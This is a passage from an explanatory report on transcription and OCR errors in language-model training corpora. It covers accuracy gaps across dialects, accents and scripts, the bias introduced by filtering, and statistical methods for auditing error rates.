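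Pleias' *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons Datasets Documentation* calls YouTube's own transcripts "frequently faulty" and describes replacing them with the output of a newer speech recogniser. The two datasets have 441,206 hours of automatic transcriptions. The documentation gives no error rates for either kind of transcript, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### How SPoRC filtered its podcasts

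Litterer and colleagues had a limited budget and more than 650,000 hours of audio to transcribe for SPoRC, so they used whisper-base, a version of Whisper with 74 million parameters, instead of a large one with about 1.5 billion. It ran on ordinary processors for about 220,000 processor-hours and produced 6.6 billion words, or about 6,000 per episode.

The researchers noticed that Whisper sometimes repeated a phrase many times, especially during silence, music or a change of language. They counted every sequence of four words in each transcript and removed the episode if a single sequence made up more than 5% of the total. This removed about 11% of the data. They then checked more than 100 segments by hand and found only one with invented text, which was easy to filter out because its time stamps came after the end of the recording.

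They concluded that invented text was largely not a problem in their data. That is reasonable for their purpose of studying the topics and guests of podcasts, but the check is less reassuring for a training corpus. Finding one case in 100 segments is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and a single episode contains many segments.

The filter also catches only extreme loops. In an episode with 6,000 words of real speech, "thank you for watching" would have to appear more than 375 times to exceed the limit. Longer loops are even harder to catch. The filter would never remove a repeated passage of 20 different words, however often it repeated, because each of its four-word sequences can make up at most a twentieth of the text. The requests to subscribe in the Ethiopian broadcast would probably have passed too, because if the first ten minutes contained 1,500 words, the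 most common sequence would make up only about 2% of the transcript.

Isolated phrases also pass the filter. If Whisper added "thank you for watching" to the end of 1% of the episodes, the phrase would appear in the corpus about 11,000 times where nobody had said it.

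## Accents, dialects, languages and scripts with higher error rates

Speech recognisers make more errors on some accents, dialects and languages than on others, and text recognisers make more errors on some scripts. If a corpus builder runs one recogniser over a whole collection, the worst text comes from particular groups of speakers and writers. Many of these groups have little typed text online, so a corpus relies more on converted speech and scans for them than for other groups.

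### Black and white speakers of American English

The best-known measurement comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It compared 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five recognisers had a higher rate for Black speakers.

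The error rate rose with the use of African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of the dialect's features, and their median word error rate was 20%, close to that of the white speakers. In Princeville, North Carolina, where people used about four times as many of these features, the median was 38%.

Newer recognisers make far fewer errors, but they still make more for Black speakers than for white speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. For the most accurate recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rates were 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

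The difference in error rates between the two groups was 16 percentage points in the 2020 study and less than 6 here, while the ratio rose from about 1.8 to 3. The recordings are too different for this to count as a trend, since people speak more clearly when they read a prompt than in an interview. For a training corpus, the absolute rates probably matter more than the ratio, because they determine how many wrong words a model trains on.

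It is less clear whether pronunciation or grammar causes most of the errors. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers to pronunciation, because it was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases. They also found that public language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average, although GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability to "he's a pastor" than to "he a pastor".

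But comparing identical phrases holds grammar constant, so it cannot rule out grammar as another cause. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the word error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening "test" to "tes'" mostly affected that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of the recognisers made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

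### Accents and second-language speakers

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether the gap in word error rate (WER) between accents closes as speech recognisers improve. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets and, for each dataset, compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

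The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. The gaps are for the worst accent in each dataset, so they are larger than those for a typical accent. The test included only 16 recognisers, so it could also have missed a modest improvement. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the problem will disappear by itself.

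A speaker's first language explains some of the variation. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, scored languages by how distantly they are related to English and tested four recognisers on six datasets. In five datasets, WER generally rose with distance. The exception was the set of read prompts that Ginjala and colleagues also used. Its speakers all lived in the United States, and four listeners who tried to tell the native speakers from the second-language speakers were right only 59% of the time, so many of the second-language speakers may have had little foreign accent left. Distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation.

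A larger model can transcribe accented speech less accurately than a smaller one. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests on 511 Indian-accented recordings, the small, medium and large-v3 versions of Whisper had word error rates of 17.6%, 13.2% and 19.0%. About half of large-v3's errors were added words, many of them in repetition loops. On American accents, it added about one word per hundred. It also transcribed the Indian-accented phrase "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

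Silence in a recording raises error rates more for some speakers than for others. Inserting a pause a quarter as long as the recording raised the WER of Whisper's small version more than fourfold on African accents but hardly changed it on Canadian accents. Whisper's tendency to invent text during silence may therefore also affect some speakers more than others.

Errors on accented speech can also be hard to spot. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined an open-source recogniser's transcripts of thirteen men with non-standard British accents. About 10% of the content was wrong. The recogniser often replaced verbs and names, usually with something that sounded similar.

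### Dialect rewritten as the standard language

A speech recogniser may transcribe dialect as the standard language. This is the speech equivalent of silent normalisation, and the usual metrics can score it higher than a faithful transcript.

*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) introduces four hours of children's stories read in Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic dialects, each transcribed once as spoken and once in Standard German. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 31% on the dialect recordings when scored against the Standard German transcripts, compared with 9% on stories read in Standard German. Its output was nearly always closer to the Standard German transcript than to what the speaker had said, so choosing a recogniser for a dialect corpus by its score against Standard German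 will favour one that removes the dialect.

Whisper standardised spelling more than grammar. Where the dialect differed only in pronunciation or word endings, Whisper wrote the standard word 75% of the time. But it often kept dialect word order, and it never used the standard construction for the few dialect possessives that the researchers checked. Dialect vocabulary caused the most trouble, with errors in 63% of cases. For example, Whisper transcribed "ausschwärma" ("spread out") as "Ausschwärmer" ("swarmers").

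Two other families of recogniser, MMS and XLS-R, have no decoder that predicts each word from the text so far, and their spelling stayed closer to the dialect. The larger XLS-R model had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect transcripts and 33% against the standard ones. It was less accurate than Whisper overall, so a corpus builder has to choose between standardised text and text that keeps more of the dialect but has more errors.

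Arabic shows the same problem in current commercial products. People write Modern Standard Arabic but speak regional dialects. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, tested twelve recognisers in October 2026 on 120 hours of speech. They work for the company that makes Sada-ASR, which had the lowest overall error rate. These are the WERs for four of the recognisers:

| Recogniser | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese |
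|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sada-ASR | 5.6% | 9.5% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 7.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 7.6% | 17.8% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.7% | 28.1% | 39.6% | 45.4% |

The newer recognisers are much better than Whisper on every dialect, but all four make at least three times as many errors on Lebanese as on Standard Arabic. Some of the counted errors are valid spellings. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a correctly recognised word can be marked wrong because the reference transcript spells it differently.

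Other errors replace dialect words with standard ones. Sada-ASR changed the Lebanese word "ktir" ("a lot") to the standard "kathir" 265 times. Microsoft's recogniser never did, so the change is avoidable. Standard Arabic made up almost half of Sada-ASR's dialect-labelled Arabic training audio, and Lebanese less than 2%. Sada-ASR also dropped a letter from some Lebanese verbs, which turned "he becomes" into "I become".

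Speech recognisers may also replace a language learner's words with the presumed correct form, according to earlier findings cited in *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish classes. If a learner says "he go yesterday" and the transcript has "he went yesterday", a teacher reading it can't see the mistake, and a corpus that includes it loses evidence of how second-language speakers talk.

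Recognisers transcribe some dialects so poorly that standardisation is not the main concern. *BanglaTalk* (2025) describes a voice assistant for regional dialects of Bengali whose recogniser has a WER of 74.1%, even though its developers adapted it to those dialects. They argue that a language model can still infer what the user wants. That may be enough for an assistant, which needs only the gist and can ask the user again, but a training corpus would keep the wrong words.

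### Speech assigned to the wrong language

Many pipelines identify the language before transcribing, and a mistake at this stage affects the whole recording. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper correctly identified English in all the study's recordings of Midwestern American speakers but in only 61.4% of those with a Malaysian accent. A dataset builder who kept only the recordings labelled as English would lose more than a third of the Malaysian-accented ones.

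Mislabelled speech can also make a small language seem to have more training data than it does. Whisper's training data supposedly included 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, the fourth-largest amount for any language. But Whisper translated Welsh much worse than expected for that amount of data. Its developers found that most of the supposed Welsh was English speech with English captions, which their language detector had mislabelled.

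Recordings that mix languages are harder still to transcribe, because no single language label fits them. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) used Whisper on an interview with a member of New Zealand's Chinese community, who spoke mainly English with some Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. When they had Whisper detect the language from the first 30 seconds, six of its eight versions labelled the interview as Māori.

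The wrong language label did not always lead to a higher error rate. Large-v3 had a WER of 12.1% when it labelled the interview as Māori and 30.1% when the researchers set the language to English. The sample was only 1,198 words from one interview, so it would be unwise to generalise from this result.

The Chinese phrases were transcribed badly in both cases. Some versions turned a Cantonese and Taishanese insult into "New Zealand or New Zealand", while others spelled out its sound in Latin letters, sometimes using the system for Mandarin. In another part of the same speaker's interview, a Taishanese "thank you" became "or Dear". Most of the words were English, so a transcript could have a low word error rate and still lose nearly all of the Chinese, which is the part that Cantonese speakers hoping to preserve the language care about.

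### Print in other scripts

Ignat, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, compared OCR across 60 languages. For one test, they took translations of the same 3,001 Wikipedia sentences, turned them into PDFs and read them with Tesseract and Google's commercial OCR. Because the content was the same in every language, the differences must come mainly from the language, the script and the fonts. The table gives the CERs for some of the languages:

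| Language | Script | Tesseract | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Latin | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Tamil | Tamil | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Urdu | Perso-Arabic | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Khmer | Khmer | 26.1% | 9.0% |
| Sorani Kurdish | Arabic | 41.6% | 29.5% |
| Burmese | Myanmar | 64.6% | 9.8% |

The script alone does not explain these results. Tamil script looks nothing like the Latin alphabet, yet both engines read it almost perfectly from clean PDFs. Standard Arabic had a CER of 3.9% with Google's engine, far below the 29.5% for Sorani Kurdish, which uses a version of the same script.

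Ignat and colleagues also tested existing PDFs of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found higher error rates. Google's engine averaged 13.9% for Southeast Asian scripts and 11.2% for Tamil. Some of these results look unreliable. Both engines had a CER of about 25% for Swedish and 58% for Māori, which use the Latin alphabet and gave hardly any errors in the other test. Two very different engines are unlikely to have almost exactly the same error rates, so the reference texts probably did not match the PDFs. The results for Armenian, at about 40% with both engines, may have the same problem. The test on identical sentences is therefore better evidence of a gap between languages, although it understates the errors on real scans.

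Recent vision-language models still make many errors on Arabic books. In *Reading or Guessing?*, the best of five had a median character error rate of 10.5% on lines from printed Arabic books, compared with 24.6% for Tesseract and 3.1% for Kraken, which had trained on similar books. Kraken's result suggests that the main problem is a lack of suitable training data rather than the script itself.

A typeface can cause similar problems even in a language with plenty of text. Printers used Fraktur for much of German publishing until the 1940s. The FineBooks results come from pages without Fraktur, so they do not show how well the same models would read most older German books.

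### Three rounds of OCR for Tamil books

*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes building a corpus for a language model trained mainly on Tamil, which has many readers but few clean digital books. In one batch of 8,053 PDFs from a Tamil digital library, 5,006 had only page images or no text in the file. Even PDFs with text could be useless. A 225-page textbook of spoken Tamil yielded 320,902 characters, none of them Tamil, because the book used Latin letters or an old font encoding.

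They first ran Tesseract's fastest Tamil model on 4,438 PDFs, or 625,048 pages, because speed mattered with so many books. A second program, indic-ocr, then read 142,271 pages of textbooks and library books. It produced long runaway outputs on worksheets, and 12% of the pages took about 70% of the computing time. Finally, they paid for an OCR service from the Indian company Sarvam to reread 358 badly damaged books. Sarvam's output on damaged scans averaged 0.23 on a scale where higher scores mean more garbled text, compared with 0.91 for the text they already had.

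None of the project's filters could detect OCR errors that produced another real Tamil word, such as தாடியும் for நாடியும், which differs by one letter. The score for garbled text also flagged 29% of a collection of readable classical texts, because their old vocabulary was rare in modern web text.

OCR text made up only about 2% of the tokens in the main stage of training and 0.9% in the final stage, but it included books that the web hardly covers. For their first model, the developers had only 0.48 billion tokens of modern literary books, so they repeated them 3.7 times, along with any OCR errors in the books. They used OCR text only about once when training the second model.

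### Why some groups fare worse

Lack of training data is the best-supported cause of higher error rates. "Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" found that Whisper's word error rate (WER) halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training audio. At that rate, a language with a hundredth of another's audio would have about three times its WER. The amount of audio explained most of the variation between languages, but Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher WERs than predicted.

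More data may not be enough to close a gap in error rates. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser performed unequally across dialects even though its training data was balanced between them. Developers may also fail to notice when a new version gets worse on an accent. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 tests on English that developers had reported for the recognisers in their study, and only 12 accounted for different accents.

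A second likely cause is that recognisers favour common words, so they may replace a dialect word with a more common one, as they may with a smudged "Perera". Ginjala and colleagues found that Granite-8B, a recogniser built on a large language model, had a smaller relative gap between ethnic groups than any version of Whisper, although such recognisers might be expected to do worse because they have trained on so much standard written English.

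A speech recogniser's error rates may differ more between accents when it compresses the sound heavily before passing it to the language model. Among three recognisers of similar size, the one that compressed most had the largest gap between accents. But it had a smaller gap between ethnic groups than the one that compressed least, so this explanation is tentative.

Tokenizers, which split text into the tokens a model processes, may add to the problem for some scripts. Developers usually fit them to text dominated by a few languages. Kumaresan and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a widely used language model, uses an average of 1.35 tokens per English word and 9.44 per Tamil word. Tamil writes many vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and the Qwen2.5 tokenizer splits words at each sign. The tokenizer Kumaresan and colleagues developed uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word.

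This could affect a VLM that uses such a tokenizer for OCR. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per page, it could output about 3,000 English words but only about 430 Tamil ones. It would also have more chances to make a mistake in each Tamil word. If every token had an independent 0.2% chance of being wrong, 0.3% of English words and 1.9% of Tamil words would contain an error. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the later tokens of a word are easier to predict than the first. Kumaresan and colleagues measured only the number of tokens, not the effect on OCR.

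### How filtering turns wrong words into missing words

Dataset builders often remove transcripts that seem to have too many errors. If they apply the same threshold to all groups, they remove more text from the groups for which recognisers make the most errors.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of speakers each supply 1,000 hours of recordings. A filter drops every transcript above a fixed error rate, which removes 5% of the first group's hours and 45% of the second's. The corpus now has 950 hours from the first group and 550 from the second, whose share has fallen from 50% to 37%. The filter lowers the corpus's error rate, the usual measure of quality, but much of the second group's speech is now missing instead of mistranscribed.

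In Koenecke and colleagues' data, discarding every clip with an average WER above 50% would have removed 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Among the Black speakers, more of the speech from Rochester than from Princeville would have remained, so the surviving clips would have made African American English look closer to standard English than it was.

A filter can also reject good text. On the Tamil project, a native speaker and a volunteer reviewed 41 passages that one rule had rejected and found 37 of them usable. That rule caused about half of all rejections. It had seemed safe because the developers had checked only how rarely it rejected clean text, not how many of its rejections were mistakes.

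*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American English appears in ordinary web text, using a classifier to search twelve pretraining corpora. In most of them, the classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English, which is probably too high because human readers found no features of the dialect in many of the labelled documents. Most of the 16 filters tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English. In C4, a widely used web corpus, a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had labelled as African American English.

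None of these studies trained a language model on transcripts from different groups and compared the results. They therefore don't directly show that gaps in speech recognition accuracy make language models worse at understanding or writing a dialect, though that is a reasonable inference. The effect could be small if a model learns the dialect from other sources, such as social media and song lyrics, or large if transcripts are its main source.

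Ignat and colleagues tested how OCR errors in training data affect a model, though the model was a translator. They used an existing model to translate clean Khmer, Pashto and Tamil text into English, added common OCR errors to the original text, and trained a translator from English on the resulting pairs. The translator therefore learned to produce text containing those errors. The errors made little difference to its translations up to a CER of about 4%.

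Above that level, the effect depended on the type of error. At a CER of 20%, wrong characters lowered the translation score by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, while missing or extra characters lowered it by about 2. Noisy text was still better than none. In a separate test on Nepali, 30,000 sentences extracted from books with Tesseract raised the score from almost zero to 7.5.

Google's engine met this 4% limit for Tamil and Russian in the test on clean PDFs, but not for Khmer, Burmese or Sorani Kurdish. However, the limit comes from training on at most 20,000 sentences, and a language model pretrained on billions of words could be more or less sensitive to errors.

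## Measuring errors without a reference transcript

Ignat and colleagues found that OCR errors in training data did little harm to a translation model up to a character error rate (CER) of about 4%. Dataset builders can only apply such a limit if they know the error rate of their own text, and usually they don't. Calculating it requires a reference transcript, and transcribing a million newspaper pages by hand is impractical.

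Without a reference transcript, corpus builders can estimate the error rate by having people transcribe a small random sample of the original pages or recordings. They can also run automatic detectors over the whole corpus to find signs of damage, such as digits in the middle of words. The detectors flag some correct text and miss many errors, so builders use the more reliable hand transcriptions to measure how often each happens.

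### The steps of an audit

1. Divide the corpus by source, date, language and recogniser. A single average could hide a group of German books in Fraktur that came out far worse than the rest.
2. Draw a random sample from each group. It should come from the list of original pages or recordings, because a page that the software skipped has no converted text and could never turn up in a sample of the text.
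3. Transcribe the sample by hand from the original, without reading the software's version first. Someone who has already seen a fluent wrong guess is more likely to accept it.
4. Run automatic detectors on the whole corpus.
5. Compare the detectors' results with the hand transcripts, and use the comparison to correct the corpus-wide figures.

The correction in step 5 takes a little algebra. Suppose a share *e* of all words is wrong. The detector catches a share *c* of the wrong words and mistakenly flags a share *f* of the correct ones. The total share it flags is then *ce* + *f*(1 − *e*), which gives:

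*e* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If a detector flags 2.1% of the words in a corpus, and in the sample it catches 40% of wrong words and flags 0.5% of correct ones, the estimated error rate is (2.1 − 0.5)/(40 − 0.5), or about 4%, nearly twice the share it flagged.

The builder calculates a rate for the whole corpus by averaging the groups' rates, weighted by how much text each group contains. Weighting by pages would be misleading because a page of the Boston newspapers has about 17 times as many tokens as a page of the Harvard books.

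### How many pages to check

Auditors who find no invented text in 300 independently drawn pages cannot conclude that the true rate is zero. If a share *p* of all pages contains invented text, the chance that 300 drawn pages contain none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditors can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In the Boston collection, 1% would be nearly 15,000 pages.

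If auditors find no cases in *n* pages, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean pages. The limit applies to each group separately, so a corpus with 12 groups needs 3,600 clean pages, 300 from each, to reach a 1% limit in every group. The estimate is still rough if auditors find a few cases. If 3 of 300 pages contain invented text, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

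This arithmetic is valid only if each page is independent evidence. Pages from the same book aren't independent because they have the same type and paper, so a recogniser that reads one page accurately will probably read the next accurately too.

Suppose that 5% of the books in a collection have faint print, and that a vision-language model (VLM) invents text only in those books, on a fifth of their pages, for an overall rate of 1%. An audit of one page from each of 300 books would have about a 5% chance of missing the problem. If the 300 pages instead came from 30 books, ten from each, the chance would rise to about 25%, because the sample would often include few or no faint books.

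Auditors who need several pages per book can treat the book as the unit, as FineBooks did when it resampled whole volumes for its confidence intervals. Resampling doesn't help when the auditors have found no errors, because every new draw also has none. The cautious approach then is to count books rather than pages. If the sampled pages of thirty books contain no invented text, a similar check could still find some in up to 9.5% of books. Auditors can likewise treat a podcast episode as the unit, because its segments share speakers and a microphone.

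### A worked audit of old Polish print

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, built to train language models. Nearly all of it is OCR text from the Internet Archive, mostly newspapers and magazines. A much smaller part comes from Wolne Lektury, an online library of literature transcribed by people.

Kocur ran four simple rules on every word. They flag:

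- a stray symbol inside a word
- a digit attached to a letter
- a capital letter after a small one, as in "SokoŁa"
- a word of four or more letters without a vowel

The rules flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned text and 0.26% of those in the transcribed literature. Because the literature contains no OCR errors, Kocur treated 0.26% as the false alarm rate and subtracted it to get an estimated error rate of 1.57% for the scanned text. Most of the flags were for stray symbols.

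Using clean text as a control is a good idea, and many builders could copy it with little effort. But the subtraction is only right if the rules catch every wrong word and raise false alarms equally often in both sources. Newspapers contain more prices and abbreviations than novels, so their false alarm rate may well be higher. The share of flagged words also varies widely within the control. Half of the transcribed documents had no flagged words, but the rules flagged 77% of the words in one, more than in any scanned document.

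To measure the actual error rate, Kocur drew 20 passages of about 400 characters from 12 scanned documents and was able to correct 11 of them by hand. In those 11, the CER was 0.68% and the word error rate (WER) was 4.71%. If the WER is close to the true share of wrong words, the formula above implies that the four rules catch only about a third of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on 658 words and the WER counts a split word as two errors. Still, 1.57% appears to be well below the real rate.

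The other nine passages, 45% of the sample, could not be corrected. In some, the lines of two columns alternated. In others, a fragment of a neighbouring article appeared in the text, or a clause broke off in the middle of a word and something unrelated followed. The character rules detect none of this, because every word can be intact, so the 0.68% figure alone would make the corpus seem to be in excellent condition.

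With 20 passages, the 95% confidence interval around that 45% runs from about 23% to 68%, and the uncertainty is actually larger because some passages came from the same document. The sample also excluded roughly 78,000 documents that arrived after Kocur had chosen the 12 it drew on.

The audit's main weakness is that Kocur did not have the page images and had to reconstruct each passage from context. Kocur may have left in wrong words that fitted the sentence, so the true CER could be higher. With the images, someone could also have transcribed the nine scrambled passages, which would have given the audit an error rate for all 20.

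### Dates and words that do not belong

An encyclopedia in the Polish corpus contains "r. 1989" ("in the year 1989") where the printed date was 1289. None of the four character rules would flag this mistake, since 1989 is a well-formed number.

Kocur checked for text published after 1918 by searching for words such as "gestapo" and "internet" and for later years in date phrases. The check was meant to find modern books with wrong catalogue dates, but it also found old books in which the OCR had misread a year. Similar searches should help detect modern facts that VLMs add to old pages.

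Getting the word list right took a lot of reading. "Stalin" had to be removed because it appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and "samolot" (aeroplane) because the word was already in use by 1918. Even a year that looks impossible can be correct, as in a 1908 report about a loan that ran until 1968.

A search for anachronisms finds a misread year only if the resulting year is too late to appear in the book. It would not have found the error if the software had turned 1289 into 1389.

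### Detectors that look only at the text

A simple detector looks up each word in a list of known words and reports the share it finds. *OCR Quality Assessment using Unigram Language Data* provides such lists in a compressed format that makes lookup fast. The method converts every digit to 0 before the lookup so that the list need not contain every number. 1289 and 1989 both become "0000", so the detector cannot distinguish them.

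Word-frequency likelihood replaces the yes-or-no lookup with a probability. The detector takes each word's frequency in a large body of clean text and averages the logarithms:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(word)

Common words raise the score, and a string like "Revs" or "b1ue" lowers it sharply. The formula ignores word order, so shuffling all the words on a page doesn't change its score. Rare surnames and technical terms lower the score just as garbled words do.

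Clérice's *Ground-truth Free Evaluation of HTR on Old French and Latin Medieval Literary Manuscripts* explains that checks based on vocabulary or short letter sequences have worked for modern languages but are difficult to apply where spelling varies as much as it did in Old French and medieval Latin. A word list from the same period as the text helps, if one exists.

Cargnelutti and colleagues calculated tokenizability for the Boston newspapers, a score that compares the number of words with the number of tokens they produce. An English word averages about 1.25 tokens, and garbled words usually break into more. The average score was 86.85 for Tesseract's output and 87.35 for the output of the VLM dots.mocr, a tiny difference given that the two recognisers' word counts differed by 8%. Cargnelutti and colleagues call the score very coarse and warn that unusual vocabulary can lower it. It would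 be useless for Tamil with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which uses more than nine tokens for a correctly spelled Tamil word.

OCRoscope, which Langlais and colleagues built for Common Corpus, uses language identification to score OCR quality. Software can usually identify the language of a long text even if it contains many errors, but it often fails on a short, garbled piece. OCRoscope therefore identifies the language of the whole document, then that of every run of seven consecutive words. The score is the share of runs whose detected language matches the document's. Langlais and colleagues chose an old identifier, cld2, because its successor handles noise better and would separate good documents from bad ones less clearly.

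On a badly damaged French newspaper from 1793, OCRoscope failed to recognise 41% of the seven-word runs, for a score of 59%. The French National Library estimated that 85% of the newspaper's words were valid. These figures are compatible because one garbled word can affect seven overlapping runs. If 15% of words were wrong at random, 68% of runs would contain at least one error. An OCRoscope score is useful for ranking documents, but it does not measure the share of correct words.

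Langlais and colleagues also trained OCRerrcr, a 400-million-parameter model that marks individual words as probable errors. In the sentence "They did not approach cer, but turned away and passed irom her presence", it marks "cer" and "irom". It is more accurate than OCRoscope, particularly on documents with few errors, but slower. Its training set had only about 1,000 labelled documents, and PleIAs, the company behind both tools, lists only English, French and German as the model's languages.

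OCRerrcr can use the surrounding words, so it could in principle catch some real-word errors, such as "fame" for "same". The other detectors here are very unlikely to catch them, and none of the detectors can recognise a fluent invented sentence. If a builder switches from a traditional recogniser to a VLM, these scores may improve partly because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

Some builders use a language model to judge the text instead. *DocOCR-Eval* (2026) uses one to correct each recogniser's output, then ranks highest the recogniser whose text changes least. This requires no hand transcription, but it favours a recogniser whose mistakes are plausible enough for the correcting model to leave them unchanged. Language models can miss even severe damage. Kumaresan and colleagues describe a question-and-answer example whose source passage was so corrupted that one repeated letter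 made up 236 of its 242 consonants. The judging model scored the example 0.97 because the answer faithfully copied the only readable words.

### Checking a detector by reading

For their Tamil corpus, Kumaresan and colleagues built a garble score from three rates:

*g* = unknown words + short fragments + 2 × impossible spellings

Each term is a share of the document's Tamil words. A word counts as known if it appears at least three times in 400,000 clean web documents. Impossible spellings, such as a vowel sign where Tamil does not allow one, count double. A document with 20% unknown words, 5% fragments and 6% impossible spellings would score 0.37. Kumaresan and colleagues labelled documents scoring 0.35 or higher as damaged and those scoring 0.45 or higher as garbled.

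They then read 20 documents that the score had flagged and 20 that it had not. Of the flagged documents, 12 were so garbled that a reader could not follow a sizeable part, seven were damaged but readable, and one was clean. Of the nine documents above the stricter limit of 0.45, eight were garbled and one was damaged but readable.

All ten unflagged documents from the web were clean, but three of the ten from OCR were garbled. In all three, the lines of two columns were interleaved, the same fault that spoiled much of Kocur's sample. The score didn't detect this because each word was valid Tamil.

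Reading unflagged documents as well as flagged ones makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose a collection has 10,000 OCR documents and the score flags 2,000 of them. If the sample is representative, about 1,200 of the flagged documents are garbled (60%), but so are about 2,400 of the unflagged ones (30%). Someone who read only flagged documents would conclude that the score worked fairly well, without learning that it had missed most of the garbled documents. The 30% comes from only ten unflagged OCR documents, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and it would have been worth reading more of them.

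Builders can also test a detector on pages that other people have already graded. *OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025) provides 1,000 pages from academic papers, textbooks, e-books and other documents, with VLM transcriptions graded from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor). Builders can use the grades to check whether a detector ranks bad pages below good ones. The grades don't provide an error rate or replace a sample from the builder's own corpus.

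### Confidence, length and a second recogniser

A recogniser assigns a probability to every token it outputs. These probabilities are useful for flagging possible errors, but they are not in the finished text, so the builder has to save them during conversion.

How to combine token probabilities depends on the purpose. Suppose a VLM gives 500 tokens of a page a probability of 0.999 each and one doubtful surname 0.3. The average is still above 0.997, but the minimum is 0.3, which flags the surname. Multiplying the probabilities also works for short texts, but on long pages the product falls even if nothing is wrong. Five hundred tokens at 0.999 give a product of 0.61.

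*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared these methods on records made up of short fields. With the minimum, about 95% of the time a randomly chosen correct page had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen page with an error. The product did equally well and the average slightly worse. The researchers had trained the VLM on this kind of record, so confidence will probably be a poorer guide on unfamiliar pages, especially where a VLM replaces a rare name with a common one and assigns the common name a high probability.

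Blank pages need a different check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained partly on OCR text, describes using the page image to decide whether a page is blank, because the VLM sometimes produces text for one that is.

Counting characters helps to find omissions. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), which describes a model for Thai and other languages, gives an example in which an earlier version returned only the page number from a photographed textbook page. Comparing each page's character count with those of neighbouring pages would catch this error, which a search for repetition loops would miss. The comparison would also flag title pages and illustrations.

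Running a second recogniser on the same pages gives stronger evidence. Wherever the two outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. If they disagree on 6% of words, their error rates add up to at least 6%, so the worse one has an error rate of at least 3%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both could have made the same mistake. For instance, two VLMs might both modernise "publick", while Tesseract would be more likely to keep it.

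The two recognisers also have to analyse the page layout independently. Cargnelutti and colleagues published output from both Tesseract and dots.mocr, but both read the same crops in the same order. If the layout software missed an advertisement or put two halves of an article in the wrong order, both outputs contain the same error, and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

Disagreement between recognisers is useful for finding errors, but a sample chosen this way is poorly suited to estimating the overall error rate. Barański and colleagues' error rates of 21% to 44%, for instance, apply only to the segments on which their speech recognisers disagreed most. An audit also needs a random sample of the pages or recordings on which the recognisers agree.

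### Detectors for speech

Speech recognisers also provide token probabilities, and a low average often indicates noise or an unfamiliar accent. But an average over 30 seconds hides a single doubtful name, and Whisper can assign a high probability to a "thank you" that it adds to silence. A builder can catch some of these invented phrases by checking whether a voice detector found speech at that point.

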